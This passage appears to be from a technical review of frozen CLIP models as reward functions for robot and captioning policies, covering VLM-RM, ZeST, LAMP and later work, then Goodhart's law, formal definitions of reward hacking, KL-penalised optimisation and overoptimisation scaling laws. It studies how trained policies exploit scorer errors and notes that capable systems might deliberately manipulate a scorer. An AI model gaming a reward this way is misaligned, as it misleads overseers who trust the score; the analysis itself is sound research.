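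The line between the two sentences may miss something that matters to the task, so Rocamonde and colleagues treat $\alpha$ as a setting to tune. They found that most intermediate values gave a better reward function than 0 or 1. The benefit to trained policies is less clear. Their main results with the humanoid robot all used $\alpha = 0$, so the evidence for VLM-RM comes mainly from the plain cosine. When they tried regularisation on the three poses that the robot had failed to master, an $\alpha$ of 0.2 made little difference and higher values made the results worse.

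### Realistic textures

The first tests used two classic control tasks with a known correct reward. In CartPole, a cart moves left and right to balance a pole. In MountainCar, a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The team removed the CartPole rule that ends an episode when the pole falls. If the rule had stayed, any scorer that gives positive rewards would have taught the policy to balance the pole, because longer episodes collect more reward, and the test would not have measured how well CLIP works as a reward model.

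With CLIP's reward, policies reached 100% success on CartPole. On MountainCar with its standard line-drawn graphics, the team could not train a successful policy. The reward was highest roughly at the top of the hill, as it should be, but it gave little useful guidance on the way up. When the team redrew the scene with a realistic mountain and car, policies reached 100% success for most values of $\alpha$.

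The same thing happened when the humanoid robot learned to kneel:

| Camera | Textures | Kneeling success |
|---|---|---|
| original | original | 36% |
| original | more realistic | 91% |
| fixed, angled slightly down | more realistic | 100% |

The two changes made the images more like the photographs CLIP had learned from and the robot's pose easier to see, without making kneeling physically easier. Such changes are easy to make in a simulator. The user of a real robot cannot change how the world looks, although a real camera does supply photographs. The results support the limited claim that a frozen scorer works on the kinds of image it ranks correctly. The 36% result also shows that poor domain fit can cause partial rather than complete failure, which a user might mistake for too little training.

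### Eight poses

Rocamonde and colleagues tried eight poses with the humanoid robot, using the first sentence they wrote for each. Each run lasted 10 million training steps. Five reached 100% success: kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising both arms and doing the splits. Standing with hands on hips reached 64%. Standing on one leg and standing with arms crossed stayed at 0%, and revising the sentences and settings further helped little.

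They suggest that the robot's round feet may make it impossible to stand on one leg in this simulator. The other two poses look much like ordinary standing, and they suspect that CLIP cannot detect such small differences. If so, the robot will not learn to cross its arms however long it trains on CLIP's reward, because the reward barely changes when it crosses them.

The researchers acknowledge that their evaluation was basic. For each pose, they made four training runs and evaluated the checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy) with the highest CLIP reward. One author then watched 100 episodes and counted each as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half the time. A single rater with a stake in the outcome is a weak judge of borderline cases, though the team also published videos.

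A success rate of 100% describes one checkpoint chosen from four runs, and the other three runs may have done worse. But choosing the checkpoint by CLIP reward makes the results better evidence against reward hacking. If the policies had learned to fool CLIP, the rater would most likely have seen it in the checkpoint with the highest CLIP reward.

### Model size and EPIC distance

The claim that larger models make better rewards is based on the kneeling task. The team compared four CLIP models by training policies with each and by measuring the quality of each reward function directly with EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) distance.

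EPIC compares two reward functions without the expense of training a policy. It first adjusts both so that differences that cannot change the best policy no longer count, and then computes their correlation $\rho$ over a set of states:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{1 - \rho}$$

The distance is 0 for rewards that agree perfectly, about 0.71 for unrelated rewards and 1 for exact opposites. When the reward depends only on the state that the robot reaches, the adjustment merely subtracts a constant, which leaves the correlation as it was. The comparison here was between CLIP's reward and a human label, 1 for kneeling and 0 for anything else. In that case

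$$\rho = \frac{\text{sd}(\text{label})}{\text{sd}(\text{CLIP reward})} \times \big(\text{mean CLIP reward when kneeling} - \text{mean CLIP reward otherwise}\big)$$

where sd is the standard deviation. For example, suppose that half of the states show kneeling, that CLIP's rewards have a standard deviation of 0.02, and that kneeling scores 0.02 higher on average. Then $\rho$ is 0.5 and so is the distance.

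The distance fell steadily as the models grew, but kneeling success did not rise steadily with it:

| CLIP model, smallest to largest | Kneeling success |
|---|---|
| RN50 | 0% |
| ViT-L-14 | 0% |
| ViT-H-14 | 0% |
| ViT-bigG-14 | 100% |

Rocamonde and colleagues note that such jumps are common in large models and hard to predict. A likely reason is that EPIC distance depends on averages, while training pushes a policy toward the highest reward. Suppose a scorer gives kneeling states a higher reward than other states on average, but gives one crouch a slightly higher reward than kneeling. Its EPIC distance may be fairly low, yet a policy trained for long enough will learn to crouch and have a 0% success rate at kneeling. A small improvement in the scorer that puts kneeling ahead of the crouch would barely change the distance, but could raise success to 100%.

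The EPIC distance also depends on the choice of states. The labelled images show what a policy trained with the largest model did on its way to kneeling, so they may not include the poses that a policy trained with a smaller model would find and settle on. A low EPIC distance is therefore only weak evidence that a scorer will work in training. The jump comes from one task with two training runs per model, which is enough to show that model size can matter a great deal but not what size other tasks need.

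### What a sentence leaves out

Rocamonde and colleagues expect better models to fix many of the failures they saw, but they concede that some problems will persist. The sentence describing the task may not fully specify what the user wants, in which case even a scorer that matches it perfectly would reward the wrong behaviour. In their own evaluation, for example, the sentence was "a humanoid robot kneeling", but the rater also required both knees to touch the floor and the robot to keep its balance. The policy met these conditions, although the sentence did not mention them.

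They expect the risk to grow with more complex tasks, which are harder to describe in one sentence. For such tasks they suggest a VLM that can discuss the goal with the user. They also call it "crucial to use independent monitoring" to check that policies trained on automated feedback behave as intended. They leave testing how well these rewards withstand optimisation to future work.

### Other ways to compute the reward

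Goal-baseline regularisation measures how much better an image fits a sentence than it fits a baseline, rather than how well it fits the sentence alone. Two other groups arrived at versions of the same idea.

In ZeST, a method that Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022) presented in *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?*, the user describes a change rather than an end state. The goal might be two pictures from the internet, one of a closed microwave and one of an open one. If $s_0$ is the vector of the robot's first image, $s_t$ that of its current image, and $g_0$ and $g$ those of the two goal pictures, the score is

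$$\cos(s_t - s_0,\; g - g_0)$$

The score is high when the robot's scene has changed in the same direction as the goal pictures. Anything that stays the same, such as the kitchen wall, largely cancels out.

Cui and colleagues tested how well CLIP could pick out successful moments from recordings of a simulated robot in a kitchen. They took the 25 images with the highest scores and counted how many showed the finished task. The result depended heavily on how they had specified the goal:

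| Goal given as | Share of top 25 images showing the finished task |
|---|---|
| pictures of the same kitchen | 90.8% |
| pictures from the internet | 60.7% |
| drawings | 41.9% |
| text | 9.8% |
| random choice, for comparison | 11.4% |

ZeST is thus good evidence that CLIP can score pictures against other pictures, but it gives little support for rewards from sentences. With internet pictures as goals, it also supplied the reward for a policy that learned entirely from recordings and achieved 90.8% of an expert's return, against 80.7% for a policy that imitated the recordings. Cui and colleagues note that they often had to remove the robot's arm from view because it interfered with the scores, and that the method does not suit tasks in which only an object's position changes. Rocamonde and colleagues later succeeded with sentences, but they used the largest public CLIP model of the day,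 and a body's pose takes up more of the picture than a turned knob does.

Adeniji, Xie and colleagues (2023) were more sceptical in *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning*. They plotted the scores of three frozen models, including CLIP with ZeST's method, over expert demonstrations of robot tasks. The scores were very noisy and did not rise smoothly as the robot made progress. They concluded that a policy trained on these scores was unlikely to reach a stable solution. Their method, LAMP, therefore uses a frozen scorer only in a first phase, in which the robot practises many different instructions. The robot then learns the actual task from a hand-written reward.

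LAMP's main scorer is R3M, a model trained on videos of people's daily activities. When Adeniji and colleagues used CLIP instead, they computed the reward as

$$r_t = (s_t - s_0) \cdot (g - g_0)$$

where $g$ is the vector of an instruction such as "open microwave" and $g_0$ that of its opposite, "close microwave". Multiplied out, this is $s_t \cdot g - s_t \cdot g_0$ minus the value of the same expression at the start. It is the quantity that decides the goal-baseline reward at full strength, with the opposite action as the baseline and the first image as the zero point.

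Robots that had practised with LAMP learned new tasks faster than robots that started from nothing, and at least as fast as robots that had practised by seeking out novelty alone. CLIP was tested as the scorer on only one task, picking up a cup, and did reasonably well. But the scorer's contribution is hard to isolate. In the main experiments, its reward had a weight of only 10%, and a reward for novelty had the other 90%. When the team removed the novelty reward and replaced the instructions with snippets of Shakespeare, the robots later learned to pick up the cup about as well as those that had practised with real instructions. Some of the benefit may therefore come from practising with varied rewards of any kind. When the team restored the novelty reward, the Shakespeare version did much worse than the version with real instructions, so the instructions did matter in that setting.

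Baumli, Baveja and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) made the most optimistic case in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*. They used frozen, off-the-shelf CLIP models as the only reward for agents that each learned many goals, thousands in all. In one set of tasks, the agent had to find, lift or move objects in a simulated house. In another, it had to open apps on an Android phone.

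Their reward uses CLIP as a classifier. A softmax over the goal and a fixed set of other goals gives the probability $p$ that the current image shows the right one. The reward is 1 if $p$ exceeds a threshold $\beta$ and 0 otherwise, and a reward of 1 ends the episode. Because every image that passes the threshold earns the same reward, the agent has no incentive to push CLIP's score to extremes. However, an image that passes by mistake also earns the full reward.

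This experiment tested for reward hacking more directly than the humanoid one, because the simulators recorded true success, which the agents never saw. True success rose with CLIP's reward but stayed lower. Baumli and colleagues never saw true success fall while CLIP's reward kept rising, but they claim this only for the amount of training they ran. They also compared CLIP models ranging from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and found that larger ones judged recorded episodes more accurately and produced better agents.

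The wording of the goals made a large difference. "Screenshot of [app] on Android" worked better than "Open [app]". Baumli and colleagues suggest this is because CLIP learned from captions, which describe what a picture shows and rarely give commands.

### Frozen CLIP rewards since 2025

Researchers still use frozen CLIP for control, but usually as one part of a larger reward or as a baseline for a new method. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), a paper on self-driving cars, says a VLM reward is usually defined as the cosine similarity between the image and goal embeddings. *MARVL* (2026) calls this reward a common choice for robots, then uses a correctly performed button press to show how poorly it can match the task.

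Ziakas and Russo (2025), in *VITA*, keep CLIP frozen but do not use its cosine similarity. A single image often cannot show whether someone is folding a shirt or unfolding it, so they add a small module that estimates how far a task has progressed and updates itself with every new image. They trained this module on 2,986 robot demonstrations, so the scorer is partly trained, unlike off-the-shelf CLIP. On held-out videos of successful demonstrations, the rank correlation between each method's scores and the order of the frames was 0.782 for VITA, 0.038 for the plain cosine and 0.029 for the cosine with goal-baseline regularisation.

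The two low figures are a serious problem for the plain cosine on this kind of task, because a score that does not rise during a successful demonstration cannot guide a robot through the task. VITA's high figure is less conclusive. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey of 114 methods, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out that a score based only on elapsed time, without using the video, would get a perfect 1.000.

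Ziakas and Russo also used the scores to train policies for ten simulated tasks. VITA's policies scored 0.815, compared with 0.779 for the simulator's hand-written reward, although the margins of error overlap. The other CLIP-based rewards scored between 0.746 and 0.785. These include the plain cosine and its regularised version, which came close even though they did so badly on the videos. This is probably because the policies learned only from recordings of experts, so a poor reward had little chance to make them worse.

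In *Reward-Zero*, Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026) combine CLIP's score with a penalty for resembling the first image, and add the result to hand-written rewards for simulated robots. They report that the robots learned faster and succeeded more often than with the hand-written rewards alone. In a small test, the score correctly rose from one stage of a task to the next 72% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that first described each image in words. That method also took about two seconds per image, while CLIP took about five milliseconds, a difference that matters when training needs millions of rewards.

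Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, gave a simulated car a small bonus when the view matched descriptions of safe driving. The share of episodes with very high collision costs fell from 31.6% to 19.4% in the hardest traffic but rose from 14.0% to 32.7% in the easiest. Some of the improvement in hard traffic may come from cars that barely moved. With the bonus, 28.6% of episodes had no collisions and almost no progress, compared with 5.2% without it. In a separate racing simulator, Tetteh and Fleming found no sign that CLIP's scores changed before a collision, so the bonus probably did not help in hard traffic by giving early warning of danger.

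When CLIP's plain cosine score is used as a baseline, it tends to do worse than the newer method. In *CoRe* (2026), for example, policies trained with CLIP's score did worse on five tasks with real robot arms than policies trained with the new method. But these comparisons often use smaller versions of CLIP than the one that succeeded in 2023. VITA uses ViT-B/32, *VLM-AR3L* (2026) uses a version of ViT-L/14, and *MVR* (2026) tests VLM-RM with ViT-H-14, the size at which Rocamonde and colleagues recorded 0% success at kneeling. Results like these show that newer methods beat smaller CLIP models, but not how they would compare with the largest.

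Most work has nevertheless moved away from CLIP. Liang and colleagues place VLM-RM among the early methods, and describe recent ones, such as RoboReward, as trained on recordings of robots succeeding and failing. They test 27 scorers, but not plain CLIP. They also argue that training a policy demands more of a scorer than any other use, because training pushes the policy toward situations where a high score does not mean success at the task.

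## The case against: why optimising a fixed scorer goes wrong

When CLIP's reward worked, as it did for the kneeling robot, the highest-scoring outputs were also good ones. The pessimistic view is that nobody can count on this, because training searches for the highest-scoring outputs, and those tend to include the scorer's worst mistakes. This general idea is known as Goodhart's law, usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who described the effect in monetary policy in 1975.

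### High scores and high errors

We can write any score as the true value of an output plus an error:

$$S = V + X$$

An output can score high because it is good or because the scorer overrates it. Selecting for a high $S$ therefore selects for a high $V$ and also for a high $X$. In the simplest case, $V$ and $X$ are independent and normally distributed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for the true value that we should then expect from an output with score $s$:

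$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S = s] = \mathbb{E}[V] + (s - \mathbb{E}[S])\,\frac{\text{Var}(V)}{\text{Var}(V) + \text{Var}(X)}$$

Suppose the true values of some captions have a standard deviation of 0.1, and so do the scorer's errors. A caption that scores 0.2 above the mean is then expected to be only 0.1 better than the mean, and the other 0.1 is error. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, the same caption is expected to be only 0.04 better.

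In this simple case, selection still helps because a higher score always means a higher expected true value, though the score exaggerates the improvement. Optimisation does damage only if the errors are larger among bad outputs than among good ones, or are occasionally enormous.

CLIP's errors are probably larger among bad outputs. The mismatched pairs in its training combined pictures with real captions of other pictures, so it never learned what score to give a string of words that nobody would write or a pattern of pixels that no camera would record. Nearly all such outputs are worthless, so a high score for one of them is a large error. If CLIP is frozen, the error remains, and every later update rewards it again.

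### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can diverge from a goal. Regressional Goodhart is the case above, where the measure equals the goal plus random noise. If we pick the caption with the highest CLIPScore out of 100, that score will usually overstate the caption's quality. Any measure that isn't exact has this problem.

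Extremal Goodhart happens when selection leads to unusual outputs for which the relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Among ordinary captions of a street scene, those that name more of the visible objects may be more useful and also have a higher CLIPScore. A caption made of sixty nouns could score even higher but be useless. Sometimes the relationship was only ever a good approximation for ordinary cases, and sometimes a different one applies at the extremes, as when the wind blows harder than a gauge can measure.

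In causal Goodhart, the measure and the goal are correlated, but changing one does not change the other. Suppose photo agencies watermark their pictures and write careful captions. Watermarked pictures on the web would then match their captions unusually well, and CLIP might learn to give them higher scores. An image generator that added a watermark would raise its score without matching the prompt any better.

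Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. If a stock-photo site ranked pictures by CLIPScore, sellers would learn to edit their pictures for CLIP instead of for buyers. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such cases to the story of colonial officials in India who paid for dead cobras, so people began to breed them. Gao and colleagues thought the language models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a scorer deliberately, but expected that later systems might. The captioners, image generators and robot controllers trained with CLIP rewards are not known to plan around the scorer, so the other three variants matter more for them.

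Only regressional Goodhart is certain to occur with an imperfect scorer, and by itself it does not make outputs worse. The case against a fixed scorer therefore depends mainly on extremal and causal Goodhart.

### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is safe to optimise a proxy, however the optimisation proceeds. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected true reward of policy $\pi$, and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

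$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

The proxy and true rewards are hackable if switching from some policy $\pi'$ to another policy $\pi$ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the proxy never lowers the true reward.

In one of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all of equal true value. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it omits the kitchen. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms but has less true value.

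The robot in this example follows fixed plans, but Skalse and colleagues' main theorem covers policies that may choose actions at random, as most policies in reinforcement learning do. For such policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Considering only policies that are almost optimal under the proxy, or only those that are almost free of randomness, does not avoid this result.

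The condition is so strict that a scorer can rank every output correctly and still fail it. Suppose three captions have true values of 1, 0.6 and 0, and scores of 1, 0.4 and 0. Compare a policy that always gives the middle caption with one that picks the best or the worst by tossing a coin. The coin-tossing policy has a higher average score, 0.5 against 0.4, but a lower average true value, 0.5 against 0.6. These rewards are therefore hackable. For a single picture, the only useful scores that meet the condition are the true value multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant.

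CLIPScore should not be expected to meet that standard, but the theorem does not show that training on it will go wrong. In the example, a policy trained hard enough on the score gives the best caption every time. Under the definition, a proxy is hackable if any change of policy raises the score but lowers the true reward, however unlikely training is to make that change. The definition also counts policies that are good but score low, which do no harm if training never finds them. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They also prove that for any finite set of policies that do not all behave alike, there is a useful unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward, but this does not settle whether CLIP is such a proxy for a given set.

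*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way that is closer to what users worry about. It starts from a base policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated, and reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. For a captioner trained on CLIPScore, this means ending up worse than it was before training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than Skalse and colleagues'.

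### What the best policy looks like under a KL penalty

A formula shows how a good start can turn into such a result. With a KL penalty that ties the policy $\pi$ to the reference policy $\pi_0$ from which it started, training aims to maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,S(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The second sum is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two policies are the same. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, so a smaller $\beta$ means harder optimisation. The best policy is

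$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{S(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} \pi_0(y')\, e^{S(y')/\beta}$$

To check this, we can rewrite the objective as $\beta \log Z$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is smallest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

Each output's probability is its reference probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Suppose a captioner can produce three captions for a picture. Caption A is acceptable, B is better, and C is a meaningless string of words that the scorer overrates.

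| Caption | Reference probability | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.399 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.001 | 1.0 | 0 |

The next table gives the best policy for three strengths of the penalty.

| $\beta$ | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Mean score | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 0.600 | 0.399 | 0.001 | 0.740 | 0.779 |
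| 0.1 | 0.352 | 0.636 | 0.012 | 0.767 | 0.819 |
| 0.05 | 0.152 | 0.746 | 0.102 | 0.805 | 0.778 |
| 0.02 | 0.000 | 0.018 | 0.982 | 0.996 | 0.016 |

At first, training mostly moves probability from A to B, and the captions improve. The mean true value peaks at about 0.822, when $\beta$ is near 0.08. As $\beta$ falls further, probability shifts to C. At $\beta = 0.02$, C's score gives it a multiplier about 22,000 times as large as B's, which more than offsets its low starting probability. The mean score rises throughout, so a user who watched only the score would miss the decline in true value.

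Tests on ordinary outputs would not reveal the problem either. Under the reference policy, the correlation between score and true value in this example is 0.92, because C hardly ever appears. Hessel and colleagues' correlations for CLIPScore were also measured on ordinary outputs, so they could miss the same kind of problem.

There is an exact condition for the turning point. If we write $\lambda = 1/\beta$ and differentiate the means under $\pi^*$,

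$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}[S] = \text{Var}(S), \qquad \frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}[V] = \text{Cov}(S, V) = \text{Var}(V) + \text{Cov}(X, V)$$

A variance is never negative, so harder optimisation never lowers the mean score. The mean true value rises only while score and true value are positively correlated among the outputs the policy produces at that point. If the errors $X$ are independent of the true values $V$ under the reference policy, they stay independent under $\pi^*$, because the factor $e^{S/\beta}$ splits into $e^{V/\beta}$ and $e^{X/\beta}$. Their covariance is then zero, and the mean true value never falls. It falls only when the errors are high enough where the true value is low, as with caption C.

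As $\beta$ approaches zero, all the probability goes to the output with the highest score. Under this unlimited optimisation, the result depends on whether that output is good, however accurate the scorer is on average on the others. This is the strongest argument against trusting a fixed scorer, because a captioner can produce so many strings that the scorer very likely overrates some bad ones.

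### Measuring over-optimisation

In 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured this rise and fall in language models. Comparing a proxy with the truth at many points in training would have required a great many human judgments, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as the better. The team trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, which stayed fixed, and recorded how the gold score changed.

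They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, they trained the language model on the proxy's scores with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. They measured how far the policy had moved by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Two simple curves fitted the gold score:

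$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method, and this $\beta$ is not a penalty strength. The first curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. The second peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times its peak distance. The team chose the best-of-$n$ curve using data with $n$ up to 1,000, and the curve then correctly predicted the results for $n$ up to 60,000.

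Larger proxies did better. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ stayed about the same as the proxy grew, while $\beta$ fell. With $\alpha = 1$, lowering $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from $d = 4.5$ to $d = 10.3$ and raises its height from 1.8 to 3.1. More training data for the proxy also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance.

A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early.

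Gao and colleagues attribute the first part of each curve partly to regressional Goodhart, and the downturn mainly to extremal Goodhart. They argue that independent normal noise cannot make the true value fall, so something else must have caused the downturn. The covariance formula above leads to the same conclusion.

The experiment is good evidence about fixed scorers, because each proxy stayed frozen while the policy changed. If anything, the proxies had an advantage over CLIP, because they had learned from judgments of the quality that the gold model measured, whereas CLIP learned only which texts accompany which images. But Gao and colleagues note that their reinforcement learning curve probably does not hold near the start, where its slope is infinite, so it cannot predict the effect of RLCF's three small steps on a single image.

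### What later work confirmed and revised

Later researchers found the same pattern with other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The curve that Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from rubrics, or lists of criteria for grading an answer. On medical questions unlike those in training, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score rose to 72%. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes over-optimisation as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

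One gap in the 2022 results was the role of data, for which Gao and colleagues found no clean law. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If a proxy has learned from $M$ comparisons and the policy may move a KL divergence of $K$ from its starting point, the best attainable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

Further optimisation can help up to a divergence of about $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Beyond that, the proxy provides no more information, and the policy may exploit the proxy's errors. Because this limit grows only logarithmically, doubling the maximum possible gain requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly its fourth power.

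Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of $M$ with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With noiseless labels, their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gain, though for the smallest proxy a plain $\log M$ fitted about equally well. They selected or reweighted responses from a fixed pool rather than training a policy, so the law still needs to be tested in reinforcement learning. We cannot apply it directly to CLIP, since nobody knows how many quality comparisons its 400 million image-text pairs are equivalent to. But it suggests that the safe amount of optimisation depends on how much the scorer has learned about the task.

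Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used language models as judges to train other models to write stories, with a 32-billion-parameter judge as the gold model. They confirmed that larger judges produce better policies, even when the judge is already larger than the policy. In some runs, the policy's gold rating rose and then fell. One policy peaked at 803 and ended at 501, below the 542 that a policy reached with an untrained judge of the same size.

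Two of their results complicate the 2022 findings. Accuracy on a fixed test set did not reliably predict which judge would train the better policy, whereas Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that equally accurate proxies withstand optimisation equally well. Loosening the constraint that keeps the policy close to the reference policy also helped. The weakest setting gave the highest gold rating, 1,122, compared with 357 for the strongest. These runs may have ended before the gold rating began to fall, so the constraint may still be necessary, but the result shows that developers can miss a large improvement by stopping too early.

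All these studies use a model as the gold standard, and people might disagree with it. When Raychev and colleagues used a different model to compare two kinds of judge by the stories they had produced, the results did not clearly favour either kind, although the gold model's results had clearly favoured one. The rise and fall is well established, but where the peak lies depends on whose judgment is used as the standard.

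### Rare, enormous errors

Optimisation can also do harm through errors that are rare but enormous. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail completely when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $x$.

The proof shifts a little probability to outputs with extreme scores. Choose a high score $t$, and raise the combined probability of all outputs that score above $t$ to $c/t$. The mean score rises by about $c$ or more, since a fraction $c/t$ of the outputs now scores at least $t$. If the original probability of scoring above $t$ was $\bar F(t)$, the KL divergence is at most about

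$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{\bar F(t)}$$

With heavy tails, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the required KL divergence shrinks towards zero as $t$ increases. For example, if $c = 10$ and $\bar F(t) = t^{-3}$, raising the mean score by at least about 10 requires a KL divergence of about 0.15 at $t = 1{,}000$ and only 0.0003 at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$. If the tail is exponential, with $\bar F(t) = e^{-t}$, the required divergence stays close to 10 however large $t$ is.

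A policy can thus reach any mean score while staying almost identical to the reference policy. If the true value is not heavy-tailed, such a small change cannot improve it much, however high the score. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. But they also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses a different argument to show that the result depends on the tail of the errors. Normally distributed errors have only a weak effect, but power-law errors with a thicker tail than the goal's make score and goal negatively correlated among the top scores.

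Kwa and colleagues then tested two reward models for language and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed, both on random text and on text from a chatbot. They could not search every possible text, so they may have missed rare extreme scores. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately made a reward heavy-tailed by raising its magnitude to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping its sign. The ranking of outputs stayed the same, but under a KL penalty the gold score now rose and then collapsed. The distances between scores can therefore matter as much as their order.

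CLIPScore cannot have such a tail, because it always lies between 0 and 2.5. When a score has a range of width $w$, a policy at KL divergence $K$ from the reference can raise the mean score by at most $w\sqrt{K/2}$. At a divergence of 0.01, where the policy has barely changed, that limit is 0.18 for the full range and 0.07 for the range of about 0 to 1 that occurs in practice. Kwa and colleagues agree that a bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart, but it has a drawback when true values are unbounded. A trading program with capped profits, for instance, has no incentive to avoid the very largest losses. Caption quality has no such extremes, so the drawback is small for CLIPScore.

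The bound removes only the danger from enormous errors. Captions A, B and C all score between 0.7 and 1, and hard optimisation still ruins the result. In the 2022 experiment, the gold score also fell, although reward models seem to be light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues attribute the fall to errors that were not independent of the true values.

In one of their examples, true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scorer is exactly right about every output with a true value below −1 or above 1. For outputs in between, it adds noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The scorer is therefore right on average at every level of quality. Yet an output with an extremely high score is almost certainly a mediocre one with lucky noise, because the noise produces extreme scores far more often than real quality does. The expected true value is about 0.87 for an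 output that scores 2, but only about 0.29 for one that scores 4.

### Ways to avoid the harm

These arguments do not prove that every fixed scorer eventually fails. A score that equals the true value plus a constant ranks outputs perfectly. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that picking the best of $n$ outputs by such a score can never make things systematically worse. It also cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) in which the true reward may rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then rise as optimisation increases. Knowing that a scorer is imperfect is not enough to predict which of these will happen.

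Stopping early can avoid the harm. In the example with three captions, moderate optimisation raised the mean true value from 0.779 to 0.819. A policy also can't learn to favour an overrated output until it has produced one. If caption C has a probability of 0.001, a run that draws 20 captions has about a 2% chance of producing it, while a run that draws 10,000 is almost certain to. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the general point that typical outputs avoid extremal Goodhart and that optimising too hard leads away from them. RLCF's three steps per image thus give its policy little opportunity to exploit CLIP. But it is hard to know when to stop, because the score keeps rising after the true value has peaked, and someone who uses CLIP to avoid collecting labels has no true values to check.

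Another option is to limit the policy's choices. If we remove caption C from the example, harder optimisation moves all the probability to B, and the mean true value rises to 0.9 and stays there. RLCF's short list of candidates works similarly. It protects against absurd outputs, but not against ordinary mistakes within the list, such as ranking "cat" above "dog" for a picture of a dog.

The scorer may also be accurate enough in every state the policy can reach. A simulated robot can take up only the poses that its joints and the laws of physics allow, which are far less varied than all possible images. That may be why Rocamonde and colleagues' robot could train for 10 million steps against the largest CLIP model and still learn to kneel. Their result is a counterexample to the claim that a policy trained for long enough will always exploit a frozen scorer. With the three smaller CLIP models,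 however, the same robot never learned to kneel. Whether a scorer is accurate enough over the states a policy can reach therefore depends on both the scorer and the task, and the user has to check it each time.

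## Does the scorer have to know more than the model, and know the domain?

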